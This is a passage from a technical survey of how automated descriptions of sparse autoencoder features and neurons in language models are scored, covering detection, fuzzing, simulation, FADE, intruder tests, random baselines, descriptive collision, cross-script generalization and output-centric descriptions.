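Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of scoring with 100 passages per feature. They also compared the scores of 800 descriptions with one another, and the scores of 81 descriptions with human ratings. The table's correlations are rank correlations, and its prices are for Llama 70B, except for embedding, which uses its own small model.

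| Measure | Cost per 100,000 features | Correlation with simulation | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | $50 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Detection | $588 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Simulation | $3,600 to $18,700 | – | 0.60 |

The higher price for simulation applies when each token gets its own prompt. That is the only option with many commercial models, because their providers don't reveal the probabilities that the single-prompt version needs. Even detection costs about $5,900 per million features, far more than the $200 that Paulo and colleagues give for writing the descriptions. Generation and intervention scoring also require running the target model on new text for every feature.

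Fuzzing agrees best with simulation, presumably because both depend on finding the right token. Detection and fuzzing agree fairly well, at 0.73. Fuzzing also comes closest to human judgment, but the people in this study rated how well a description matched the active tokens in a passage, on a scale from "not related" to "describes the activation". Such ratings favor a test about tokens and barely measure false alarms on inactive text.

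Scores also vary when researchers repeat a test. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored about 250 SAE features in each of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, while varying one part of the procedure at a time. They report the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features, where 1 means every feature keeps its score and values near 0 mean the scores are mostly noise. The table gives the results for Pythia-160M first, then Apertus-8B.

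| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample of activating examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Explainer model | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

Rewording descriptions barely changes their simulation and detection scores, but scoring them on a new sample of examples changes the ranking of features almost completely. Fuzzing scores are slightly more stable across samples, but they change when the descriptions are reworded. A narrow range of scores may partly explain this low consistency, because the statistic that measures it also falls when all the features score about the same. Averages over many features are fairly stable. On Pythia, for example, mean detection scores ranged from 0.66 to 0.69 across four text collections. These scores are therefore better suited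 to comparing two ways of writing descriptions than to deciding whether one description is good enough to use as a label.

### The four measures of FADE

Since each test misses some kinds of error, Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, combine four measures.

**Clarity** compares a feature's activations on passages that a language model writes from the description with its activations on random text. If $p$ is the chance that a written passage activates the feature more than a random one does, clarity is $|2p - 1|$. For example, $p = 0.9$ gives a clarity of 0.8.

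**Responsiveness** uses existing text. A language model rates whether the described concept is absent, partly present or clearly present in passages from different activation levels. Puri and colleagues drop the partial cases and apply the same formula to the rest.

**Purity** uses the same ratings to measure whether the strongest activations belong only to the described concept. The score is the average precision of the passages ranked by activation. Each passage that contains the concept has a precision, which is the share of passages ranked at or above it that contain the concept, and the score is the average of these precisions.

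**Faithfulness** is an intervention test. Researchers scale the feature's activation by several factors and count how often the described concept appears in the model's output. The score is $(R_{\max} - R_0)/(1 - R_0)$, where $R_0$ is the concept's frequency when the feature is set to zero and $R_{\max}$ is its highest frequency at any factor. If the concept never becomes more frequent, the score is zero. A rise from 10% to 28% gives a score of 0.2.

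Responsiveness and purity can differ widely on the same ratings. Suppose five of 100 passages contain the described concept. The feature is most active on five passages about something else, next most active on the five with the concept, and inactive on the other 90. Each passage with the concept activates the feature more strongly than 90 of the 95 without it, so responsiveness is 0.89. But purity is only 0.35, because the five strongest activations are on passages without the concept.

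Clarity can be low even when responsiveness and purity are high. One feature responds to the idiom of having something "under one's belt", but its description is just "belt". Responsiveness and purity are high because the passages that activate the feature contain the word, but a model asked to write about belts won't produce the idiom.

Puri and colleagues applied the measures to 1,000 random units of each kind in layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. They generated the "new" descriptions themselves from the contexts that activated each unit most strongly.

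| Units | Descriptions | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | New | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| SAE, 16,000 features | New | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| SAE, 16,000 features | Neuronpedia | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| SAE, 65,000 features | New | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| SAE, 65,000 features | Neuronpedia | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.13 |

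SAE features do better than neurons on purity, as one would expect if they are less polysemantic, but worse on clarity. Puri and colleagues found a group of SAE features whose descriptions were roughly right but too imprecise for generating text that activates the features. The gap in faithfulness is harder to interpret because they scaled neurons and SAE features differently. They multiplied a neuron's current activation, which may be close to zero on a random prompt, but scaled an SAE feature from the highest activation they had observed, so the intervention on SAE features may simply have been much stronger.

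The larger SAE scored lower on every measure, and Puri and colleagues suspect that its narrower concepts are harder to put into words. Paulo and colleagues found instead that SAEs with more features scored higher. Their detection and fuzzing tests may penalize imprecise wording less than clarity does, but that would not explain why the larger SAE also scored lower on responsiveness in the FADE results.

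Replacing Neuronpedia's descriptions with new ones for the same features raised clarity from 0.43 to 0.57 in the smaller SAE and from 0.29 to 0.46 in the larger one. Much of the shortfall in clarity therefore came from the descriptions, which matters to anyone who wants to use them as labels. Selecting descriptions by simulation score might not have helped. Among the neuron descriptions by Choi and colleagues, the 10% with the highest simulation scores had only slightly better clarity and responsiveness than the rest, and lower purity.

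### Scoring a feature without a description

A description can score low on any of these tests because the feature has no pattern that anyone could describe, or because the explainer missed a clear one. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) separate these two causes by assessing features without descriptions.

In their main test, intruder detection, the evaluator sees five short passages. Four activate the feature at a similar strength. The fifth, the intruder, activates other features but not this one. Active tokens are marked in the first four passages, and random tokens are marked in the intruder. The evaluator must pick out the intruder, and random guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

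Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 56 SAE features from SmolLM2, a model with 135 million parameters. They were right 65% of the time, and 78% when the passages came from the strongest activations. A third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven below 30%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores put the features in a similar order (rank correlation 0.85), so a language model can take this test in place of people. Llama 3.1 8B was too weak, with 27% accuracy. Paulo and Belrose also tried a faster version that checks whether a small embedding model places the active passages close together, but it agreed much less with the human results (0.48, against 0.84 for Claude on the same measure).

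Combining this test with detection shows whether the problem is the description or the feature. For the lateness feature, evaluators should easily spot a passage about gardening among four about delays, late fees and postponed weddings. If the description "flight delays" still does badly on detection, the feature is fine and the description needs rewriting. If evaluators can't find the intruder either, a better explainer is unlikely to help, and the feature is a poor candidate for a training set of labels. The reputation feature is an exception because its pattern is in the model's output. Across the 56 features, Claude's intruder scores correlated at 0.74 with fuzzing scores and 0.59 with detection scores, so the two kinds of test could still disagree in many cases.

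Passing the test doesn't guarantee that one description fits the whole feature, because the four active passages always come from the same activation level. In a variant of the test, all five passages activate the feature, but the intruder activates it at a different strength. With four passages from the strongest tenth and an intruder from the weakest, Llama 3.1 70B found the intruder 51% of the time. If the feature meant the same thing at every strength, the model should have done no better than chance, which is 20%.

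## What a high prediction score does not show

The scorer in the earlier example recognizes 80% of a feature's active passages and wrongly accepts 10% of the inactive ones. Its balanced accuracy of 0.85 is well above the typical score in Paulo and colleagues' tests. Even with that score, the description could be a poor guide to where the feature is active in ordinary text, fit dozens of other features equally well, or describe something the model never learned. A researcher who sees the score will probably still conclude that the description is good.

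### Rare features and easy negatives

Suppose the feature is active in one passage per thousand. A corpus of 100,000 passages then contains 100 active passages and 99,900 inactive ones. The scorer accepts 80 of the active passages, but it also accepts 9,990 of the inactive ones. Only 80 of the 10,070 passages it accepts activate the feature, so its precision is 0.8%. In general,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi)\,q}$$

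where $\pi$ is the share of passages that activate the feature, $s$ is the true positive rate and $q$ is the false positive rate. In a test with equal numbers of active and inactive passages, $\pi$ is 0.5 and the same scorer has a precision of 89%.

Features that are active in one passage in a thousand are not unusually rare. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) left out features with fewer than 15 activating examples in 2 million tokens. A feature with 15 examples is active in about one 128-token passage per thousand, and the features they left out are active in even fewer.

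To reach a precision of 50% on such a feature, the scorer could accept only about eight in 10,000 inactive passages. Tests of the usual size can't measure a rate that low. Paulo and colleagues used 100 inactive passages per feature, and *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used 50. A scorer with a false positive rate of 5% has an 8% chance of correctly rejecting all 50, even though its precision on this feature would be under 2%.

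People who use the description to search a corpus, or treat it as a definition of the feature, will get mostly false alarms. This matters less to someone who already knows that the feature is active on a passage and wants to know why, because they don't have to find that passage among a thousand others. Balanced accuracy also works for comparing two descriptions of the same feature, because the base rate is the same for both. A scorer told how rare the activations are might accept fewer passages, which would reduce the false alarms.

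Choosing inactive passages at random makes the problem worse, because most have nothing to do with the feature and even a very broad description excludes them. Suppose a feature responds only to calculus, which appears in 0.1% of passages, while other mathematics appears in 2%. A perfect scorer given the description "mathematics" will accept every calculus passage and, on average, one of 50 random inactive ones. Its balanced accuracy is 0.99, but its precision in ordinary text is below 5%. If all 50 inactive passages were about algebra and geometry, its balanced accuracy would drop to 0.5.

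In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) argue that machine-written descriptions tend to be too broad and to ignore polysemanticity. Standard tests encourage this because a description scores well for covering active text and loses little for also covering inactive text. Ma and colleagues therefore look for inactive sentences that closely resemble the active ones. Testing existing methods on these sentences revealed both biases.

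Ma and colleagues also use a structured description format whose components can cover unrelated patterns separately. A single sentence works badly for a feature like the one that fires on buffers, on "buff" and on the name "Buffy", because it has to leave something out or become vague. They pair the format with a tree-based method that refines a description over several rounds, and report that both improve the descriptions.

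Similar text that does not activate the feature is especially useful when a description names something abstract. Researchers often look for "reasoning" features by comparing text that contains reasoning with text that does not. But reasoning tends to include certain words, such as "therefore", so a feature that responds only to those words would pass the comparison. *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by inserting such tokens into text without reasoning and by having a language model look for counterexamples.

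Scores on similar text also depend on how similar the text is. For the calculus feature, a passage about geometry is a harder negative than one about gardening, and a passage about integrals that happens not to activate the feature is harder still. A description that fails on the integrals may be reasonable, because the feature itself may activate unreliably. It therefore makes sense to report results on random and similar passages separately, and to check what kind of passage caused the errors.

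### Random networks and random dictionaries

Researchers usually compare prediction scores with guessing, which gives 0.5. Stronger baselines leave a much smaller gap.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models with random weights. They used the Pythia family of open models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and randomized them in three ways:

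- They replaced every weight with random noise that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights.
- They did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input.
- They used the model's own weights from before training began.

As a control, they also ran the trained model with a new random vector for every token, so the same word had a different vector each time it appeared.

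For each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B described 100 features and scored the descriptions by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores from the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. But in the smallest model the random versions scored lower, and Bricken and colleagues also found a clear gap between trained and random versions of their one-layer model. The random baseline therefore seems to become harder to beat as models grow.

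A random network does nothing useful with language, but it processes the same token similarly each time because the token's random input vector and the network's weights are fixed. An SAE can therefore find features that are active on only one token, which are easy to describe. One feature from an untrained Pythia-6.9B fires on "papers", whether the passage is about abrasive papers, proofreading or car documents. The explainer's description correctly included the word and also stated that it often refers to written documents.

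Another feature from a randomized model activates strongly on the Mississippi town of Starkville, a company called Stark Raving Solutions, and Tony Stark. Its description is about "individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something". The description was based on the meaning of the passages, but the feature was tracking a string of letters they share.

Heap and colleagues measured how widely a feature's activation is spread over different tokens, using the entropy of that distribution. The entropy is zero if all the activation falls on one token. The average entropy rises from layer to layer in trained models but stays low in random models. Trained models also have features with both a wide spread and a high score. For example, one in layer 20 of Pythia-6.9B responds to the beginnings of surnames and has an entropy of 0.64 and a score of 0.90. A feature for the word "black"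 in layer 4 scores higher, at 0.99, but has an entropy of only 0.10, a difference that an average of the scores does not show.

These results mean that a high average score is weak evidence that the features reflect something the model learned. The descriptions may still be correct. For example, "the word 'papers'" accurately describes a feature in a random network, and a prediction test should give it a high score. Heap and colleagues also don't claim that SAEs find nothing in trained models beyond what they find in random ones. If training labels are selected for high scores, a large share of them could describe single-token features, leaving few abstract ones for a model to learn from.

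Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model intact and randomized parts of the SAE. Their SAEs for Gemma 2 2B had 73,728 features. In one version, each decoder direction started as a random vector and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with that vector throughout training. GPT-4o-mini described 200 features from each SAE and used the descriptions to classify 50 active and 50 random inactive passages. The average accuracy was 0.88 for the constrained SAE and 0.90 for the normal SAE.

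This baseline is only partly random. A vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a cosine of up to 0.6 with another direction learned in training. Two random vectors with 2,304 entries, the size used in this model, typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. More importantly, training could change the encoder freely, and the encoder alone determines which passages activate a feature. So it's not surprising that the activating contexts made sense.

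In a stricter version, the encoder stayed random and training changed only the activation threshold and the decoder. About 30% of these features scored above 0.7, a far smaller share than in the normal SAE but still a lot of describable features for a random encoder. Among tens of thousands of random directions, some will line up with groups of similar texts by chance.

The version with constrained decoder directions matters most to anyone training a model to describe features from those directions. If a feature's decoder direction is mostly random, a description can be right about the contexts where the feature activates even though the direction contains little information about them. A model that sees only the direction would then have little to learn from, even if the description scores well. Korznikov and colleagues did not test this, and ordinary SAEs have no such constraint. But after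 5% of the training steps in one ordinary run, most decoder directions were still close to their random starting points, and the SAE already explained 80% of the variance in the model's vectors, compared with 86% at the end.

They also built artificial vectors from 3,200 known features to check whether SAEs found the right directions. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, the SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. But three of the four types of SAE recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them common ones, and the best type recovered 43%. The experiment did not involve descriptions, but it shows that an SAE can reconstruct its input fairly well even when most of its directions are wrong. A test that compares a feature's description with its activations would not detect that.

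Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of the evaluation methods, not a judgment of SAEs. If future studies adopt their baselines, readers will have to compare a score of 0.90 with the baseline score of 0.88 as well as with 0.5.

### One description for many features

Prediction tests score a description against one feature at a time, so a high score doesn't show whether the description fits other features just as well. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) examined 722 SAE features from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-70M that researchers had described by hand for the Sparse Feature Circuits project. The 722 features had only 235 different descriptions, and 82% of the features shared a description with at least one other. "Plural nouns" described 101 features, and "plural animate nouns" described another 36.

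McCann expresses the loss in bits. Picking out one of 722 features takes $\log_2 722 \approx 9.5$ bits of information. If $n_a$ features share description $a$, a reader who knows the description still needs $\log_2 n_a$ bits to identify the feature. The average over all $N$ features is

$$\sum_a \frac{n_a}{N} \log_2 n_a \approx 2.85 \text{ bits}$$

This is equivalent to choosing among about seven features. A unique description adds nothing to the sum, while "plural nouns" adds $\frac{101}{722} \times 6.66 \approx 0.93$ bits, nearly a third of the total.

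Some of this repetition may be correct. The features come from several layers in each of two models, and every layer has its own SAE. If a model represents plural nouns in several layers, the SAE for each of those layers could have a feature for them, and "plural nouns" would correctly describe each one. The collection also concentrates on a few topics, such as singular and plural grammar, so a random sample of features would probably share fewer descriptions.

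But repetition across layers can't explain all of the shared descriptions. The 101 features for plural nouns come from 18 sites (a site is one component of one layer), an average of more than five per site. Ten features described as "she" all come from a single site. They presumably differ in some way that the description leaves out. According to the researchers' notes, for example, some of the plural-noun features are active in scientific contexts, some mainly in prepositional phrases, and some in several languages. Nearly three quarters of the descriptions have three words or fewer, too short to include such details.

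McCann expects machine-written descriptions to have the same problem or a worse one, but did not test any. Explainers often write longer descriptions than these, so exact repeats may be less common. But descriptions with different wording can be equally uninformative. For example, "nouns in their plural form" is no more specific than "plural nouns". The short phrases that some recent pipelines require seem most likely to repeat.

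To measure the problem directly, McCann proposes discrimination scoring, which tests whether a description separates a feature $f$ from its nearest neighbors. The neighbors are the $k$ features whose active passages overlap most with those of $f$. For each neighbor $g$, the test uses pairs of passages: $t^+$ activates $f$ but not $g$, and $t^-$ activates $g$ but not $f$. A judge reads the description of $f$ and estimates the probability $J$ that each passage activates it. The score is

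$$S_{\mathrm{disc}}(f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{g} \Pr\big[J(t^+) > J(t^-)\big]$$

Suppose feature $f$ responds to integrals and its neighbor $g$ responds to derivatives. The description "calculus" fits both "the integral of a smooth function" and "take the derivative at zero" equally well, so the score will be about 0.5. The description "integrals" fits only the first text, so the score will be close to 1. McCann suggests using eight neighbors, four pairs for each neighbor, and 64 judgments per feature.

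McCann defines this score but has not computed it, so nobody knows how well existing descriptions would do. A low score could also be the fault of the SAE rather than the description. If two features are near duplicates, the few passages that activate only one of them may differ by chance, and then no description could tell the features apart.

McCann proposes an alternative that takes less work, which is to divide the detection score by the number of features that share the description. A detection score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" would then become 0.009. This seems too crude to be useful, because it penalizes justified repeats across layers as heavily as unjustified ones within a layer, and an explainer could avoid the penalty by changing a word.

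The label "plural nouns" is good enough for someone browsing a model's features. But a training set built from these labels would pair many different vectors with the same label, and a model trained on it would learn to give that answer for all of them.

### The same content in other text

A description depends on the corpus that supplied the activating contexts. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues showed this for neurons in BERT, an earlier language model from Google. The sentences from one dataset that most activated a neuron often seemed to share a simple concept, but the top sentences from another dataset seemed to share a different one. The researchers attribute this partly to each dataset covering only a narrow slice of possible sentences, so that its strongest examples can share a trait that isn't needed to activate the neuron. They recommend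 testing any interpretation on several datasets. A score computed on new passages from the same dataset would not reveal the problem, because those passages come from the same slice.

Descriptions of SAE features can also fail on unfamiliar text, although they ought to be less vulnerable because most SAE features are less polysemantic than neurons. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested this with Serbian, which people write in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. Software can convert one alphabet into the other letter by letter, so the two versions of a sentence have the same words and meaning.

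Karne ran 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian through Gemma 3 27B. The study used features that were active on both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it, and whose Neuronpedia description referred to content rather than spelling or language. If the description is right, such a feature should also be active when the same content appears in another form. The table shows how often these features were inactive when it did.

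| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the features missed Serbian about four times as often as they missed reworded English. They also missed Serbian written in Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as the same text in the Latin alphabet. The gap between the alphabets is negligible at layer 16 and grows with depth. The smaller Gemma 3 models show the same pattern.

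A layer 40 feature described as "Olympic athletes" responded to a sentence about the visually impaired Polish skier Maciej Krezel in English, Russian and Serbian Latin, but not in Serbian Cyrillic. A layer 53 feature described as "political leaders" also responded to every version of a sentence about Hu and developing countries except the Serbian Cyrillic one. For a feature described as "diseases and conditions", the only version of a sentence about infectious diseases that got no response was the Serbian Latin one.

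Karne suggests that the features work best on the forms the model saw most often in training. English makes up 40% to 45% of recent web crawls, Russian 6% to 7%, and Serbian less than 0.3%. Serbian online is more often written in the Latin alphabet than in Cyrillic. The order of the miss rates fits this explanation, but Karne doesn't test it directly.

The result is less dramatic than the fourfold difference suggests. The study selected features that were active on English and Russian, which favors those languages, so Karne treats the size of the gap between languages as an upper bound. The comparison between the two alphabets doesn't have this problem. The study also checked activations only at the last token of each sentence. A feature for Olympic athletes might well have been active on the Serbian word for "skier" but not on the last token, which would count as a miss. Finally, a more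 general feature may have represented the information when the specific one was inactive, so the model did not necessarily lose it.

It's also debatable whether these are errors in the descriptions. Descriptions by Claude Sonnet and Gemini Flash Lite led to almost the same results, and so did an analysis that included features whose descriptions were not about content, which suggests that the features are the cause. "Political leaders" may be the best short description of what the layer 53 feature does, but it leaves out where the feature stops working. Karne proposes showing the explainer contexts in several languages, or flagging features that respond inconsistently to equivalent text.

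Features can be unreliable within English too. Tian and colleagues define a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it activates on text similar to its activating examples. Like Paulo and Belrose, they test the feature without using its description. They show GPT-4.1-mini 15 activating examples and ask it to write ten similar texts. For a feature that responds to watermelon, these include a sorbet recipe and a text about a watermelon-eating competition. They estimate sensitivity as the share of the new texts that activate the feature.

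In a million-feature SAE for Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the tested features had a prediction score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. So a high score usually, but not always, went with a reliable feature. The true share of unreliable features could be different, because the test excluded rare features and those that needed more than a few words of context. These two filters removed 79% of the features in SAEs of this size.

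To check whether GPT-4.1-mini had written texts that didn't fit, people compared 62 texts that had failed to activate a high-scoring feature with that feature's real examples. They rated 79% of the texts "indistinguishable" from the examples, close to the 83% for passages that did activate the feature, and rated only one of the 62 as unrelated.

The standard detection test would almost never catch this kind of failure. Suppose one passage in a thousand mentions watermelon and the feature is active on half of those. The test takes its active passages from that half, and the description "watermelon" fits all of them. A random sample of 100 inactive passages has about a 5% chance of including any from the other half. The description can therefore get a perfect score even though half of the passages that fit it don't activate the feature.

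Larger SAEs have more of these failures. Average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 features, and between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million. Tian and colleagues found the same trend in all seven types of SAE they compared. One known cause is absorption, in which a general feature stays inactive on some relevant inputs because a more specific feature activates instead. For example, a "math" feature may fail to activate on algebra if the SAE also has an "algebra" feature. The description "math" would then be too broad, but no short phrase would be much better, because the feature covers mathematics with an exception.

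Tian and colleagues also tried giving GPT-4.1-mini a machine-written description along with the examples. This made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some descriptions were too general and imprecise.

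## What activating contexts leave out: the feature's effect on output

A description can be specific and stay accurate on unfamiliar text, yet leave out how the feature affects the model's output. One SAE feature in layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B is most active on words such as "Inauguration", "Election", "funeral" and "opening". Its description, based on activating contexts, is "References to political events and milestones". But the output words most closely associated with it are "week", "weekend", "day", "month" and "year". *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, a blog post by the researchers who examined the feature, concludes that it responds to events and promotes words about their timing, as in "election year".

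Different weights determine a feature's activation and its effect on the output. For an SAE feature, the encoder determines when it is active, and the decoder direction is what it contributes. For neuron $i$ in the block $\mathrm{act}(\tilde{\mathbf{h}}W_1)W_2$, column $i$ of $W_1$ determines the activation $a_i$. The neuron adds $a_i\mathbf{w}_i$ to the residual stream, where the fixed vector $\mathbf{w}_i$ is row $i$ of $W_2$.

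Activating contexts are direct evidence only of what activates a feature. The feature's effect on output is often related, because an SAE's decoder directions have to reconstruct vectors that the model produced on those same contexts. But later layers can use the fact that a text is about an election to predict "year", and no list of passages about elections will make that effect obvious.

### Testing descriptions by intervention

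In 2023, Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL against both the neurons' activations and their effects on output. They sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose descriptions had a simulation score of at least 0.8, so these descriptions were among the best available.

Their first test compared descriptions with activations. GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit a description and put each one in a sentence. The researchers also searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron, and had GPT-3.5 decide whether each example fit the description. On average, 64% of the examples that fit a description activated the neuron (the precision), and 50% of the examples that activated the neuron fit the description (the recall). The mean F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.56. For example, a neuron described as "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday"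 but not on "Thursday", and also on a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

These results are compatible with the high simulation scores. A neuron that is active only on "2000" but described as "the years 2000 and 2001" will probably get a perfect simulation score, because the five random excerpts are unlikely to include "2001". Recall was 50% partly because Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero, while GPT-4 had seen only the five strongest excerpts.

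The second test measured neurons' effect on output. A model should complete "The year after 2000 is" with 2001, and "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a neuron represents the year, copying its activation from the first prompt into the second should change the output from 2024 to 2001. Huang and colleagues call this an interchange intervention, and they measured how often it changed the output as expected.

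They applied it to groups of neurons with descriptions about numbers, verbs, time expressions or locations. These concepts cover about 80,000 neurons, or 27% of the model's descriptions. The tasks included converting miles to kilometers, putting a verb into the past tense and naming a country's capital. For each task, they ranked the neurons in three ways and intervened on the top 1%, 6%, 12% and so on up to 100%:

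- at random
- by how well GPT-4's descriptions matched the concept
- by how selectively the neurons activated on the concept's tokens in the test prompts

Neurons chosen by their descriptions had about as much effect as random ones, except for numbers, where they had somewhat more. Neurons chosen by their activations had far more effect on every task. In the first layer, the top 20% by activation accounted for 80% of the whole layer's effect. Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron was enough to change the answer.

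Someone who used these descriptions to decide which neurons to edit would therefore do little better than by picking at random, which is a serious problem for model editing. The neurons do have some effect, because changing all of them altered the output. The descriptions may also still be right about activation, since two neurons can both respond to numbers while one helps detect a number and the other helps compare two of them. The test counts only changes in the predicted word, so it misses a neuron that makes the right answer slightly more likely.

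The activation-based ranking also used only information about inputs. It had the advantage of using the test prompts themselves, but its success shows that such information can be a good guide to which neurons matter. The description-based ranking must therefore have failed partly because the descriptions were imprecise, rather than because they described inputs.

### Describing a feature from the words it promotes

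Explainers can also use evidence about a feature's effect on the output. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) tested two ways of collecting this evidence in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*.

The first is **vocabulary projection**. At the end of a language model, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the final vector into one number per token in the vocabulary, called a logit. A higher logit means a more probable token. Vocabulary projection applies this step directly to the feature's own vector $\mathbf{v}_f$, which is the decoder direction for an SAE feature:

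$$\mathbf{w} = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(\mathbf{v}_f)$$

Suppose the normalized vector is $(1, -1)$, and the rows of $W_U$ for "year" and "kitchen" are $(3, -1)$ and $(0.5, 1)$. The feature then adds 4 to the score of "year" and subtracts 0.5 from the score of "kitchen". GPT-4o mini receives the 50 highest and 50 lowest tokens and writes a description. The method needs one matrix multiplication and no text, but it ignores everything that later layers do with the vector.

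The second method, TokenChange, amplifies the feature. The researchers run the model on 32 random prompts of 32 tokens each, once normally and once with the feature's activation fixed at a high value. They rank tokens by their average change in logit and give the explainer the 20 at each end of the ranking. The measured change includes the effects of later layers, but an artificially strong activation may have effects that the feature never has in ordinary use.

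Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared these descriptions with context-based ones on two tests. For the **Input score**, a language model is given the description and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. Each sentence is assigned the feature's highest activation on any of its tokens, and the description passes if the average is higher for the first five sentences than for the other five. The Input score is the share of descriptions that pass.

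For the **Output score**, the researchers amplify the feature while the target model continues open-ended prompts such as "I think". They do the same with two random features. A judge reads the description and picks which of the three sets of texts it matches. The Output score is the share of correct choices, and random guessing would give 33%. The researchers set the amplification strength by how much it changes the model's output probabilities, much as Paulo and colleagues do in their intervention scoring.

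The table shows the Input score and then the Output score, in percent. "Residual" and "MLP" indicate which vectors the SAE reconstructs. The 95% confidence intervals extend 1 to 3 points on either side of each score.

| Evidence used | Gemma 2 SAE, residual | Gemma 2 SAE, MLP | Llama 3.1 SAE, residual | Llama 3.1 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activating contexts | 57, 49 | 50, 35 | 30, 72 | 86, 37 |
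| Contexts, best of many candidates | – | – | – | 90, 39 |
| Vocabulary projection | 50, 57 | 21, 37 | 18, 64 | 71, 46 |
| Amplification | 45, 55 | 22, 40 | 21, 72 | 74, 44 |
| All three, in one description | 67, 65 | 56, 49 | 36, 71 | 86, 42 |
| Three descriptions joined together | 58, 67 | 32, 50 | 29, 75 | 85, 45 |

The second row contains Choi and colleagues' neuron descriptions, which they selected by simulation score. These have the highest Input score in the table, but their Output score of 39% is only slightly better than guessing. Choosing the description that best predicts activation evidently does little to make it informative about the neuron's effect on output.

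Gur-Arieh and colleagues conclude that context-based descriptions do better on the Input score and output-based ones on the Output score. This holds for Gemma's SAE features and Llama's neurons. But for Llama's SAE features, context-based descriptions do as well on the Output score as those from amplification, and better than those from vocabulary projection. So for some SAEs, what activates a feature is apparently a good guide to what it promotes.

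Combining the evidence helped on both tests. For Gemma's residual-stream features, it raised the Input score from 57% to 67%, although the added evidence was about output. This may be partly because the words a feature promotes often also activate it. But the researchers point out that longer descriptions also tend to score higher on the Input test, because they give the writing model more chances to include at least one activating token. The test has no comparable penalty for descriptions that are too broad.

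The Output test is lenient too. The description "mathematics" would pass for a calculus feature unless one of the two random features was also mathematical. Scores for neurons and SAE features aren't comparable. An SAE feature that stays at zero on all ten sentences fails the Input test, but a neuron's activation is rarely exactly zero, so even a random description of a neuron would pass about half the time.

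The researchers also compared the context-based and projection-based descriptions of 100 Gemma features by hand. The two descriptions were similar for 41% of the features. For 23% they covered different but compatible aspects, such as events and units of time, and for another 23% the projection gave a more general version of the same concept. For the remaining 13% the descriptions had no clear connection. The sample included only descriptions that passed both tests, so contradictory pairs could be more common among features in general.

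Output-based evidence also exists for features that never activate in the corpus. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 Gemma features that were inactive in Neuronpedia's data and tried to activate them with sentences written from the output-based descriptions and with random combinations of the associated tokens. They activated 62% of the residual-stream features and 9% of the MLP features. But for 73% of the features they activated, a prompt with just the beginning-of-text marker followed by one token worked, while sentences written from the descriptions worked for only 12%. The experiment shows that many of these features can activate, but it is weaker evidence that the descriptions are right.

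Both methods depend on the model's vocabulary. For example, a feature that tracks a token's position in the text may not promote any particular set of words. The researchers also found that the Output score was noisy and that the descriptions were sensitive to the wording of the explainer's prompt.

### Describing SAE features from their weights

The word lists themselves can show which features have a simple effect on output. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, use them without an explainer or any text. For each feature they compute two projections:

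$$\mathbf{l}_E = \mathbf{w}_{\mathrm{enc}} W_E^{\top}, \qquad \mathbf{l}_U = \mathrm{FinalNorm}(\mathbf{w}_{\mathrm{dec}})\,W_U$$

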